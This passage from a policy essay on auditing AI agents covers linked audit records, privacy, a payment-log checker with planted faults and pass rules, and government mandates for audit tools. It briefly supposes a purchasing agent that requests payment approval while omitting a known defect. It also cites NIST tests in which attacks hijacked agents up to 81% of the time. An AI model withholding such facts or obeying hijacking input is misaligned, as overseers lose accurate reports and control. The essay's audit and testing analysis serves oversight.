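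If standardisation waits, each vendor will build its own format and have less reason to change it later. A reasonable compromise is to agree on a few fields first: the label, the previous record, who acted, under what permission, and the details of the action. An auditor will need these however agents communicate in two years. Brian Trammell similarly suggested that the communication group should find the smallest set of features that agents need and standardise only those.

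In the meantime, more individual drafts are appearing. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes five types of audit and a package of evidence for regulators. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) addresses how an organisation can check that authority only narrowed as it passed through a chain of other companies' agents. Munoz's proposal covers signed approvals. These drafts cover different parts of the problem, so an auditor could in principle use several of them together. But Sato's records depend on two other drafts in the same series, one on declaring intent and one on referring decisions to people, so a company that adopts the first may have to adopt all three. Sato's draft is also labelled "Standards Track", but on an individual draft that is only the status the author hopes it will reach.

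### The privacy objection

Linked records let auditors connect actions across organisations, but the same links threaten users' privacy. Flanagan contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what that person told an agent. The person might have asked for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No company needs all that information, but shared identifiers could let somebody piece it together.

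Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the information passed between companies reveals that a job exists, roughly how big it is, who handled it earlier and how the steps fit together. They add that companies routinely use similar traces from ordinary software to profile accounts.

They suggest several protections, and most of them make the auditor's work harder:

- The transparency log can hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. The auditor then depends on whoever keeps the text. A hash of something as predictable as "Pay invoice 4471" is also easy to guess unless the software mixes in a random value, and the entry still reveals that something happened at that time.
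- Software can encrypt the label so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Someone has to choose the auditor in advance.
- Each service can receive a different label, which stops services from comparing notes. It also removes the common label that the auditor would use to find the records.
- The manufacturer can replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before the request leaves the company. Only the manufacturer can then connect the bank's payment to the clerk, so the auditor has to trust the auditee for that link.

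The objection is fairly weak for the manufacturer's payments, because the bank already knows the payer, the payee and the amount. The clerk's requests are more sensitive, since a manager could use them to monitor staff. The objection is strong for a personal assistant that books medical appointments, so the user should keep the links and can disclose them in a dispute. The proposal could allow this, because Kühlewind and Birkholz intend the records for checks afterwards, not for live supervision.

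### What a shared record can settle

If all three organisations keep complete, linked records with the right fields, an auditor can establish who asked for a payment, who approved it, what limits applied and what the bank did. The auditor could then support or contradict a claim such as "the finance director approved every payment over $10,000", even when another company's agent made the payment.

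The records can't establish whether the agent acted well. Suppose the warehouse had emailed the purchasing agent to say that the goods on invoice 4471 were defective, and the agent had asked for approval without mentioning the defect. All four records would link correctly, and the payment would be within its limit. An auditor would have to read the email and judge whether a competent clerk would have told the director. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture doesn't solve the alignment of the model behind an agent.

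They want auditors to determine whether an agent's behaviour matched the user's intent, but a record contains only the user's words. A traveller who asked for a "cheap" flight may have meant a $200 fare or the lowest fare that day, and even a perfect record of the request won't show which.

Identifying the agent also doesn't identify who is responsible for it. At the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah said that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent's actions. WIMSE and OAuth credentials expire and don't name a lasting owner. The manufacturer can instead use its contract with the payment company to name who is responsible for the agent, and keep the contract for as long as the records.

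## Turning a standard into an audit tool

Even if a contract requires the purchasing agent's operator to "log every external action", two competent auditors can disagree about whether the operator did. Suppose the agent pays a supplier $7,600 at 23:58 on 31 March, and the bank dates the payment 1 April. An auditor who compares the March log with the March statement would report that the logged payment never went out. An auditor who allows for a day's delay would find it in the April statement. They could also disagree about whether a payment that the bank rejected counts as an external action. The requirement doesn't specify how to handle either case, and neither SC 42 nor the IETF has published a program that does.

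### The parts of a tool

A program alone would not make the two auditors agree, because they could still feed it different files or read its output differently. A complete tool for this requirement has seven parts:

| Part | For the purchasing agent | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record format | Each entry has a payment identifier, account, amount, time in a single time zone, and outcome | Auditors write a new converter for every vendor's log |
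| Reference implementation | A small working logger that writes entries in this format | Vendors read the format differently, and nobody can say whose log is right |
| Log checker | A program that compares the log with the bank's records | Auditors use their own methods and get different results |
| Test cases with planted faults | Pairs of logs and bank statements, some with a payment missing from the log, plus an answer key | Nobody knows what the checker misses |
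| Pass rule | How many planted faults a checker must find, and how many missing payments an operator's log may have | Each auditor decides what is good enough |
| Auditor's guide | How to get statements directly from the bank, and what to do about a mismatch | An auditor runs the program on a statement that the operator edited |
| Maintainer | A paid team that fixes bugs and adds new kinds of fault | The checker stops working when a bank changes its file format |

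The log checker could work in four steps:

1. It converts both records to the same currency units and time zone.
2. It pairs entries that share a payment identifier, and reports any pair with different accounts or amounts.
3. It pairs the remaining entries by account and amount if their times are within two days of each other, and uses each entry only once.
4. It lists every entry in either record that still has no partner.

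Small choices in these steps can change the result. Suppose the agent pays the same supplier $450 twice in one day but logs only one payment. If the checker can use an entry more than once, it will match both bank payments to the single log entry and miss the omission. Shortening the two-day limit would cause false alarms at weekends, while lengthening it would let the checker match an unlogged payment to the entry for an unrelated payment of the same amount. Someone has to fix these details in advance, or two programs that both follow the standard can give different results.

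The planted faults show whether the checker works. To test the agent's logging directly, the auditor also needs a mock bank, software that accepts the agent's test payments and keeps its own list of them.

### An illustrative acceptance test

Somebody other than the checker's developer should test it before auditors rely on it. The numbers below are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them:

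- The tester runs the checker on 100 logs, each missing one payment that appears on the bank statement. The checker must find at least 95 of these omissions.
- The tester also runs it on 100 clean logs. The checker may raise a false alarm on at most two.

The mix of omissions matters as much as the total. The tester could use 20 each of five kinds: an ordinary payment, the last payment of the month, one of two identical payments, a foreign-currency payment, and one payment from a batch that the bank shows as a single sum. A checker that can't handle batches would then score at most 80 out of 100 and fail. If only three of the 100 logs involved batches, the same checker could pass. The clean logs should also include awkward but legitimate cases, such as refunds, bank fees and payments near midnight, because easy logs wouldn't reveal a checker's tendency to raise false alarms.

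A checker that passes by finding exactly 95 of the 100 omissions could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 90%. If it raises two false alarms in 100 clean logs, its true false-alarm rate could be about 6%. The rule can also reject a good checker. One that finds 95% of omissions in the long run would reach the required 95 only about 62% of the time, so a developer who wants to pass reliably needs a checker that finds more than 97%.

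False alarms matter more when omissions are rare. Suppose auditors check 1,000 monthly logs, of which 20 are missing a payment. A checker that barely meets the pass rule finds 19 of the 20 but also flags about 20 of the 980 clean logs. About half of its alarms are false, so the auditor's guide should require a call to the bank before anyone reports a violation.

A target of 95% seems attainable, since Dai and colleagues caught 97% of alterations with a separate ledger, though on short coding tasks. The test doesn't cover payments from accounts the auditor doesn't know about, so the guide should have auditors ask the bank for a list of all the company's accounts.

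The guide needs a test too. Two audit firms could independently examine the same 20 sets of records, and the guide would pass if they reached the same verdict on at least 19. This threshold is also illustrative. Disagreements between the firms would show which instructions are ambiguous.

### Why standards bodies usually stop at the text

Volunteer labour is probably the main reason. Employers lend experts to a committee to draft and discuss a document, and the work largely stops when the committee publishes it. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but if a bank changes its statement format, somebody has to fix the log checker that month.

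ISO also depends on selling its documents. A useful test suite quotes or closely paraphrases the requirement next to each test, so a free suite would give away part of what ISO sells. The IETF doesn't have this problem because its documents are free. It also lets anyone reuse the code in them, and its encryption specifications often include worked examples that programmers can use to check their software.

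A standards body may also worry about liability. If its checker misses a $9,000 payment, the supplier or lender who relied on the checker may sue. But publishing only text doesn't fully protect a standards body. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court held the American Association of Blood Banks partly liable for a patient's HIV infection, because it had not recommended a screening test that blood banks could have used. A standards body can limit the risk with a disclaimer, insurance, and a published list of the faults its tool can't find.

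Committees also fear favouring one product. If SC 42 built its reference logger on the logging framework that one vendor already uses, that vendor's competitors would have to rewrite their software. Requiring two independent implementations reduces this problem but gives the volunteers more work.

These obstacles can all be overcome. SC 29, which works alongside SC 42 under the same joint committee, has published reference software and test files for MPEG video and audio formats. Its members had a strong reason to contribute, because a video that plays on only one company's devices is hard to sell. Vendors of AI agents have less reason to contribute to audit tools, because they lose much less when an auditor can't read their logs.

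### How others produced tools

Five public tools from other fields and from AI testing show who can do the work that committees leave undone:

| Tool | What it tests | Who paid | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's automated cryptographic testing | Encryption products | The US government, with fees from laboratories | NIST |
| Inferno | Access to US health records | The US government's health IT office | The same office, with the non-profit MITRE as a contractor |
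| web-platform-tests | Web browsers | Browser companies, mainly through salaries | Engineers at those companies, and volunteers |
| Inspect | AI models and agents | The UK government | The UK AI Security Institute, with outside contributors |
| AI Verify | AI models and companies' processes | Singapore's government, with support from companies | The AI Verify Foundation |

NIST and its Canadian counterpart have run a programme for validating cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, since 1995. US federal agencies have to buy validated products, so vendors have a strong reason to submit theirs. Testing an encryption algorithm is now largely automatic. The laboratory tells NIST's server which algorithms a product supports, and the server sends test inputs without the answers. The laboratory runs the inputs through the product and returns the results, which the server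 checks.

NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the first 164 modules they tested, and in about a quarter of the algorithm implementations. The algorithm tests are automated, but testing a whole module still takes human reviewers, and vendors have sometimes waited more than a year for a certificate. A log checker could be automated too, because it only has to check whether each payment is in the log. Judging whether an agent described a dispute honestly would be more like testing a whole module, because it takes human judgment.

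The programme also validated products that used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST withdrew its recommendation of this generator in 2014, after reports that the US National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it. The weakness was in the standard, which the products had followed correctly. A checker built on a record format with no approval field would have the same kind of weakness.

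The US government's health IT office paid for Inferno, a tool that sends requests to a health-record system and checks each reply. Makers of these systems faced a legal deadline. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required makers of certified systems to let other software retrieve patients' data without special effort, and a 2020 rule named the technical standard, FHIR, which the standards organisation HL7 had written. Makers originally had until May 2022 to supply the new interface, but the government extended the deadline to 31 December 2022 during the pandemic.

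Developers can run Inferno for free before they go to an authorised laboratory, so they can find most of their faults early. The office also approved a commercial alternative. A system that passes with sample patients can still fail on a hospital's real data, so the 2020 rule also required developers to test their products in actual use. An operator of a purchasing agent would need the same two steps, testing first with planted faults and then with its own bank statements.

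Browser makers built web-platform-tests, a shared test suite, though no law required it. The suite contains well over a million checks, such as whether a browser places a button where the standard requires. Engineers at Google and Mozilla write tests while they work on their own browsers, and software copies those tests into the shared suite. The group that maintains the HTML standard expects a test with each change to the requirements, and writing the test exposes ambiguous wording while its author can still fix it. Browser companies pay for this work because users notice when a page breaks. A manufacturer using an AI agent can't notice a missing log entry as easily, so agent vendors would probably contribute less without outside pressure.

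The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks and a way of scoring them, and Inspect runs the agent and records each step. Outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, adopted it, which shows that a government body can produce a tool that specialists want to use. But Inspect sets no pass mark, and two auditors who choose different tasks can't compare their results.

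AI Verify shows how quickly such a tool can become outdated. Singapore began piloting it in 2022 and released the code in 2023. It could test a conventional model such as the loan classifier, but by then companies were buying language models, which it couldn't test. Singapore added a second toolkit for those in 2024. A 2025 pilot paired 17 companies that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. The participants learned not to expect ready-made test data that fitted each use. With a general tool for purchasing agents, somebody would likewise have to write the test invoices.

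### AIUC-1 and the accountants

A private company can offer a test before a committee agrees on one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a standard for agents called AIUC-1. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC-1 also turns existing frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework, into more practical requirements, so it depends partly on text that public bodies wrote.

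In October 2026 AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA announced a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai explains that the accountant's part is a SOC 2 examination, which covers a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 is meant to cover the risks particular to agents, which SOC 2 doesn't address.

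As evidence that the purchasing agent can resist a forged invoice, a certificate for the agent would be more useful to the manufacturer than a 42001 certificate, because someone has attacked the agent to test it. The manufacturer should still ask which scenarios resembled its own invoices and how many the agent failed. The certificate also wouldn't prove that the log included every payment in March.

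AIUC combines more roles than a standards body normally would. According to Schellman, its business covers certification, auditing and insurance for agents. It also accredits AIUC-1 auditors. Insurance gives AIUC a reason to want accurate tests, since it could lose money on an agent that fails. But it may also gain customers by making certification easier, and no outside body accredits its auditors, as one does for ISO/IEC 42001. Other organizations, including the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, did help write the standard, and more than 60 security leaders belong to its consortium.

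The accountants' half of the offering also has a weakness. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* describes practitioners signing SOC reports within days or weeks, and warns that unrealistic deadlines can call their independence into question. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA wants peer reviewers to look for problems in firms that do many SOC 2 examinations. The AICPA publishes the magazine, so the profession itself is admitting these problems. Agent certificates could develop the same problems if customers start to demand them and vendors shop for the fastest auditor.

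### NIST's agent initiative

NIST could offer a public alternative. It launched its agent initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: to support industry-led standards, to encourage open-source protocols, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. In it, NIST promised guidelines and "further deliverables" in the following months but did not name a test tool or give a delivery date.

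Most of the later work on agents was also text. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They include keeping evidence and checking that monitoring systems work. A set of planted faults would help with that check. The same month, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agents' identity and permissions.

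NIST knows how to test AI systems. In July 2026 it announced a programme that grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It has also tested whether attackers can hijack agents, using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that places agents in simulated settings, including a bank. NIST ran it on agents that used a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while a new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but the result is a good argument for paying a maintainer, because an auditor who had used only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

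### A standing board instead of fixed tests

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed standards can't keep up with AI and propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. Their model is the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues new guidance when accountants meet a new problem.

They point out that developers retrain models on recent public data, so a published test may end up in the training material. They also warn that companies tend to do just enough to meet any numerical limit. Under the illustrative pass rule, a developer might stop improving its checker once it found 95 omissions. Publishing the exact score would give the developer a reason to continue. To reduce the risk of models being trained on the test, the maintainer could keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly.

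A board might publish standards only, accredit auditors, or produce some tests itself. Manheim and colleagues leave that choice to a coalition of companies, auditors and governments, and say that the board's funding and structure will be critical. They concede that a board would not by itself prevent companies from capturing the process. Their case for continuous revision is strong for tests of an agent's behaviour but weaker for a log checker, because the arithmetic of matching payments won't change with the next model.

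### Whether standards bodies should produce the tools

The best argument for having a standards body make the audit tool is legitimacy. A vendor that fails a test from a competitor or an insurer can dismiss it as self-serving. That would be harder if national bodies from dozens of countries had approved the test after answering the vendor's comments. A standards body also doesn't sell agents, and its network could bring the same checker to auditors in many countries.

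Producing the tool would also improve the standard. Anyone programming a rule such as "log every external action" soon has to decide how to handle rejected payments and payments made near midnight. A committee that builds the tool while drafting the standard can put those decisions in the text, whereas an outside firm writing the tool three years later would have to make them on its own.

Most objections to standards bodies making audit tools are about whether committees can do the work. SC 42, whose projects can take three years or more, is too slow to keep up with new attacks. Its experts know how to negotiate requirements, but many have never maintained software that thousands of people use. With enough money, the committee could hire engineers who have, but that wouldn't speed up its votes, so it would also have to let the tool's maintainer add test cases without a ballot.

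Capture is harder to deal with. A company can hide a weak test in a technical setting, such as a ten-day limit for matching payments, whereas it would have to defend a weak requirement in a document that everyone reads. Open code helps because a critic can submit an example of a missing payment that the checker fails to find. The committee should also give auditors and people who bear the losses a say over the pass rule, and bar a vendor's employees from deciding disputes about its product.

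If every auditor uses a single official checker, they will also all miss the same faults, just as auditors with the same AI model do. Standards bodies should therefore prioritize the record format, the test cases and the pass rule, and let several developers build checkers that must pass the tests. They could still commission one free checker for small firms to use and for other developers to compare theirs with.

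Under this arrangement, a standards body would handle the parts where its legitimacy matters most, and paid engineers would do the daily maintenance. NIST's cryptographic testing already works similarly, with one set of official tests for many competing products. For purchasing agents, SC 42 could agree on the fields and the pass rule, and a funded team outside the committee could update the planted faults every month. The AUDIT proposal could supply fields for payments that pass through several companies, if the IETF takes it up.

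## Writing a mandate with a deadline

A mandate with a deadline has to work indirectly, because no government can order ISO or the IETF to produce a log checker. ISO is a private association of national standards bodies, and volunteers write the IETF's drafts and can stop whenever they like. Some governments run their national standards body and so control one vote in SC 42, but they can't make the other members write, agree or hurry. A mandate can still bind a public agency, fund the work, and change what companies gain or lose when a standard arrives.

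### What a government can do instead

EU law lets the European Commission formally ask CEN and CENELEC to write standards by a set date, and the two organisations then have a month to accept or refuse. They have a good reason to accept, because a standard that the EU cites in its Official Journal gains a legal status that no competing text has. But the Commission can't fine them if they accept and then miss the deadline.

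Governments can give binding orders to their own agencies. Congress or the president can order NIST to publish a test suite by a fixed date, and NIST's staff can write the software themselves. A 1995 US law requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary bodies where practical, so NIST would normally give SC 42 or the IETF a chance to contribute first. But the next government can cancel the order, and companies abroad have little reason to follow one country's text.

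A grant can directly address the shortage of labour by paying engineers to build a tool and keep it working. If it pays mainly for experts' travel, it will mostly produce more meetings, so the contract should tie payment to working software.

Public purchasing rules already push vendors of encryption products to go through NIST's tests, and such rules can also push vendors to follow IETF documents. In 2005 the US budget office told federal agencies to make their main networks ready for IPv6, the IETF's newer system of internet addresses, by June 2008. NIST later set up a programme to test products for it. Many agencies met the deadline by showing that their networks could carry IPv6 traffic, then went on using the old system. A purchasing rule for AI agents should therefore cover the logs of agents in use as well as the product on the day of sale.

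The law can reward companies for following a standard. The EU presumes that companies that do so meet its legal requirements, while some US proposals would limit their liability for harm. Either reward is useful only if the standard is good. A weak standard that gave companies legal immunity would leave victims worse off than having no standard.

Finally, a government can announce in advance what will apply if the standard is late. This fallback is probably the most important measure, because without it a company that dislikes a coming duty gains from every month of delay. The EU formally had a fallback when its AI standards ran late.

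### The EU's requests to CEN and CENELEC

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act came into force. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a presentation from the secretariat of JTC 21, gives the deadline as April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they were still behind in April 2025 and expected to finish in 2026.

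Two months later the European Commission replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known as M/613. It covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only 69 days away. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could arrive about a week before the finished work was due. JTC 21's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026. That isn't the date in the decision, but it is more plausible, and a deadline puts little pressure on people who don't believe it.

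M/613 also usefully requires CEN and CENELEC to report every three months, give the Commission access to their project plan, and show how they involved small firms and civil society. Where applicable, their standards must include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. This is the closest the EU has come to asking for an audit tool. But "where applicable" allows standards that include none of these, and the instructions on logging only require CEN and CENELEC to cover everything in Article 12. They could therefore deliver standards in all ten areas without giving an auditor anything to run.

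CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes what the two bodies called exceptional measures, taken in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry vote could skip the final vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves a few months but removes national bodies' last chance to reject a text that a small group has written.

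The first standard, EN 18286, was ready in July 2026. It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". The Commission checks each standard against the Act before citing it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, so this check took three months. By then, nearly 41 months had passed since the first request.

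EN 18286 helps a company organise its compliance, but for an auditor it has much the same limits as a 42001 certificate. CEN and CENELEC delivered this management standard first, and standards for the areas where an auditor most needs tests, such as logging and robustness, were to follow. When a deadline is judged by the number of documents delivered, a committee has an incentive to finish the easiest ones first.

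### Postponement and the unused fallback

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. On 24 July, nine days before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the postponement to delays in standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* called this the second missed deadline.

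The postponement was fair to companies that had waited for standards in good faith, but it also rewarded delay. Many companies that send experts to JTC 21 have to comply with the Act, and the late standards gave them 16 more months. This matters even if nobody delayed on purpose, because no employer had a reason to lend the committee more engineers.

JTC 21's secretariat reasonably argues in its defence that the standards are complex and the first of their kind, that many of the experts had never drafted one, and that agreement among so many interests takes time. These are good reasons to set a later deadline at the start, but they don't justify leaving the law with nothing to apply when the deadline passes.

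Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", detailed technical rules of its own, if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It can do so only if no suitable harmonised standard is available or expected within a reasonable time. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from a harmonised standard. Companies that don't follow them must justify their own solution as equivalent. When the EU cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission repeals the specifications.

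In April 2025 a spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. But Article 41 permits the Commission to act without requiring it to, sets no date for a decision, and provides no staff to write the rules, so postponing the duties was easier. M/613's fallback clause would have kept an earlier decision in force if CEN and CENELEC had refused the request, but it cites a decision number from 2019 instead of the 2023 request, apparently by mistake.

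The Commission first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which was the better choice because otherwise a slow committee would have decided when the law began.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into AI standard-setting after a complaint about how open and inclusive the process was. The Ombudsman observed at the time that CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The consumer organisation ANEC took part in work on the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a committee in a hurry depends most on people who can attend every meeting, and they usually work for large companies.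 A mandate that shortens the timetable should therefore also pay for the time of people who could not otherwise attend.

### Three American deadlines

US governments have set comparable deadlines in accounting, elections and AI:

| Mandate | Deadline | Deliverable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 270 days | A working regulator for company auditors | Ready on day 269 |
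| Help America Vote Act, October 2002 | 1 January 2006 for states' voting systems | Guidelines for testing voting machines, and accredited laboratories | Guidelines 19 days before the deadline, first laboratories in 2007, first certified system in 2009 |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 270 days | NIST guidelines, and testing environments for AI | Several documents and a test platform on day 270 |

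Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act created the PCAOB, the auditors' regulator that Brundage and colleagues take as a model, and gave it a secure income from fees on public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to confirm within 270 days that the PCAOB could do its job, and audit firms then had another 180 days to register. The PCAOB saved time by adopting the profession's existing standards as interim rules and revising them later. A mandate for AI audits could follow the same sequence by setting up the supervisor first, then registering auditors, and then introducing stricter rules.

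The same Act required auditors to examine companies' internal financial controls, but the SEC repeatedly postponed this for small companies because of the cost. In 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. That may have been right for small companies, but Congress could have made the exemption openly at the start instead of letting it grow out of repeated extensions.

The voting law set a deadline for new machines that fell before the new tests for them were ready. Congress created an Election Assistance Commission to adopt guidelines for voting machines, with technical help from NIST, but its members took office about ten months late, and the guidelines followed in December 2005. By then states had received roughly $3 billion in federal money, and many had already bought machines to meet the January deadline. The commission accredited its first laboratories more than a year later. The same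 problem will arise with AI agents if companies have to commission audits before auditors have common tests.

President Biden's 2023 executive order comes closest to a mandate for an audit tool. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines and help make testing environments available. On 26 July 2024, exactly on time, NIST released guidance on generative AI and on secure software development, a first draft on the misuse of powerful models, and Dioptra, an open-source platform for measuring how attacks affect AI models. The deadline worked, but NIST already had a version of Dioptra, first released in 2022. The platform worked best with models that testers could download, which many of the leading models didn't allow, and it had no pass mark. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the documents and the software survived. That is a good reason to demand something people can still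 use if the mandate is revoked.

The mandates that were met quickly built on existing work and were addressed to organizations the government could instruct. This suggests starting with a narrow deliverable for AI agents, such as a payment-log checker, and adding harder tests later.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as having four layers. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

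The design is sensible and resembles what banks already do, but it had no dates at first. The companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December at a meeting with the government's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

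There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, let the auditor begin in 2028, and still keep its promise. It is also odd that the auditor is due a month before the standards it would presumably audit against. A company may well ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work.

Even the auditor's task is unclear. In Mascellino's account, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In the White House's December statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the auditor will "monitor model safety". The first task resembles a review of a company's management, the second requires testing the models, and the third sounds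 like permanent surveillance. Because the task is unclear and independence is undefined, as Desai complains, each company can buy a different service under the same name.

No penalty applies either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it formal self-regulation. The signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The task force has told AI companies it won't tolerate late notification of incidents or failure to take responsibility. However, Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI task force starts work*, reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle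 AI.

The accord still has some force. All six companies have publicly promised to do the same things by the same day, so journalists and investors can easily see which ones fail. The government could make the accord much more useful by adding two deadlines. Each company would publish the scope of its audit and any other business it does with the auditor by 31 January, and a first report by 30 June 2027. Six months should be enough for an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

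### Bills for independent verification

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a stricter proposal, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers of the most capable models to obtain audits from "independent verification organizations", according to ML Strategies. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the renamed NIST centre. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

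Under the draft, CAISI's director would license and oversee the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* instead describes the verifiers as state-licensed, with audits twice a year and a shield from liability. A federal licence would hold all verifiers to the same rules, while state licences could let them choose the state with the easiest requirements. The liability shield might attract firms to a new and risky profession, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. A shield that doesn't cover gross negligence would be a better compromise.

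The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports the bill and calls the proposed verification a "crash test" of the products. CAISI would decide what level of risk is acceptable, with advice from other agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. The bill would fix two weaknesses of the accord, because the developer would no longer choose the criteria and a bad result could have consequences.

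The draft would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Illinois has already passed SB 315, which requires audits that no profession yet exists to perform. If the federal ban took effect before the first federal verifier was licensed, the US would temporarily have less compulsory auditing than it has now. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state audit duties in force until federal audits begin.

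California has taken a more voluntary route. Its 2025 law on the most capable models requires large developers to disclose third-party evaluations, according to Alston & Bird. SB 813 would set up voluntary panels to test AI models and applications. The idea behind the bill, which the non-profit Fathom promotes, is to give some legal immunity to companies that prove they follow safety standards, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the sponsors of SB 813 and a second bill, AB 1405, began amending them to work together.

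Whichever of these bills passes, licensed verifiers will need to use the same tests to reach comparable verdicts. When a legislature requires audits, it should also require the tests to be published, with an earlier deadline for publication than for the audits.

### A model mandate

Suppose a government wants every auditor to have a reliable way of checking whether an agent's log includes all its payments. The numbers and dates below are illustrative:

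| Element | What the mandate requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | A named public agency delivers the tool. It invites SC 42 and the IETF to contribute, and they have 30 days to answer | Waiting for a body that nobody can order |
| Deliverable | A record format, a working checker, logs with planted faults and an auditor's guide, all free to use | A document that repeats the law in other words |
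| Acceptance test | A laboratory that didn't build the checker runs it on hidden logs and publishes the result | Empty standards delivered on time |
| Interim dates | A draft format on 1 April 2027, a working checker on 1 July, the final test on 1 October | Learning about a delay on the last day |
| Money | $1.5 million to build and test it, and $600,000 a year for maintenance | Volunteers who leave after publication |
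| Fallback | If a standards body hasn't published a format that passes by 1 October, the agency's format applies until one does | Delay that benefits regulated companies |
| Review | New faults every six months, and a full review by outsiders after two years | A test that vendors have learned to pass |

The mandate could go to NIST in the US and, in the EU, to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service. An agency can miss a deadline too, but a minister or a parliamentary committee can demand an explanation from its director and move the budget elsewhere, which nobody can do to the members of SC 42.

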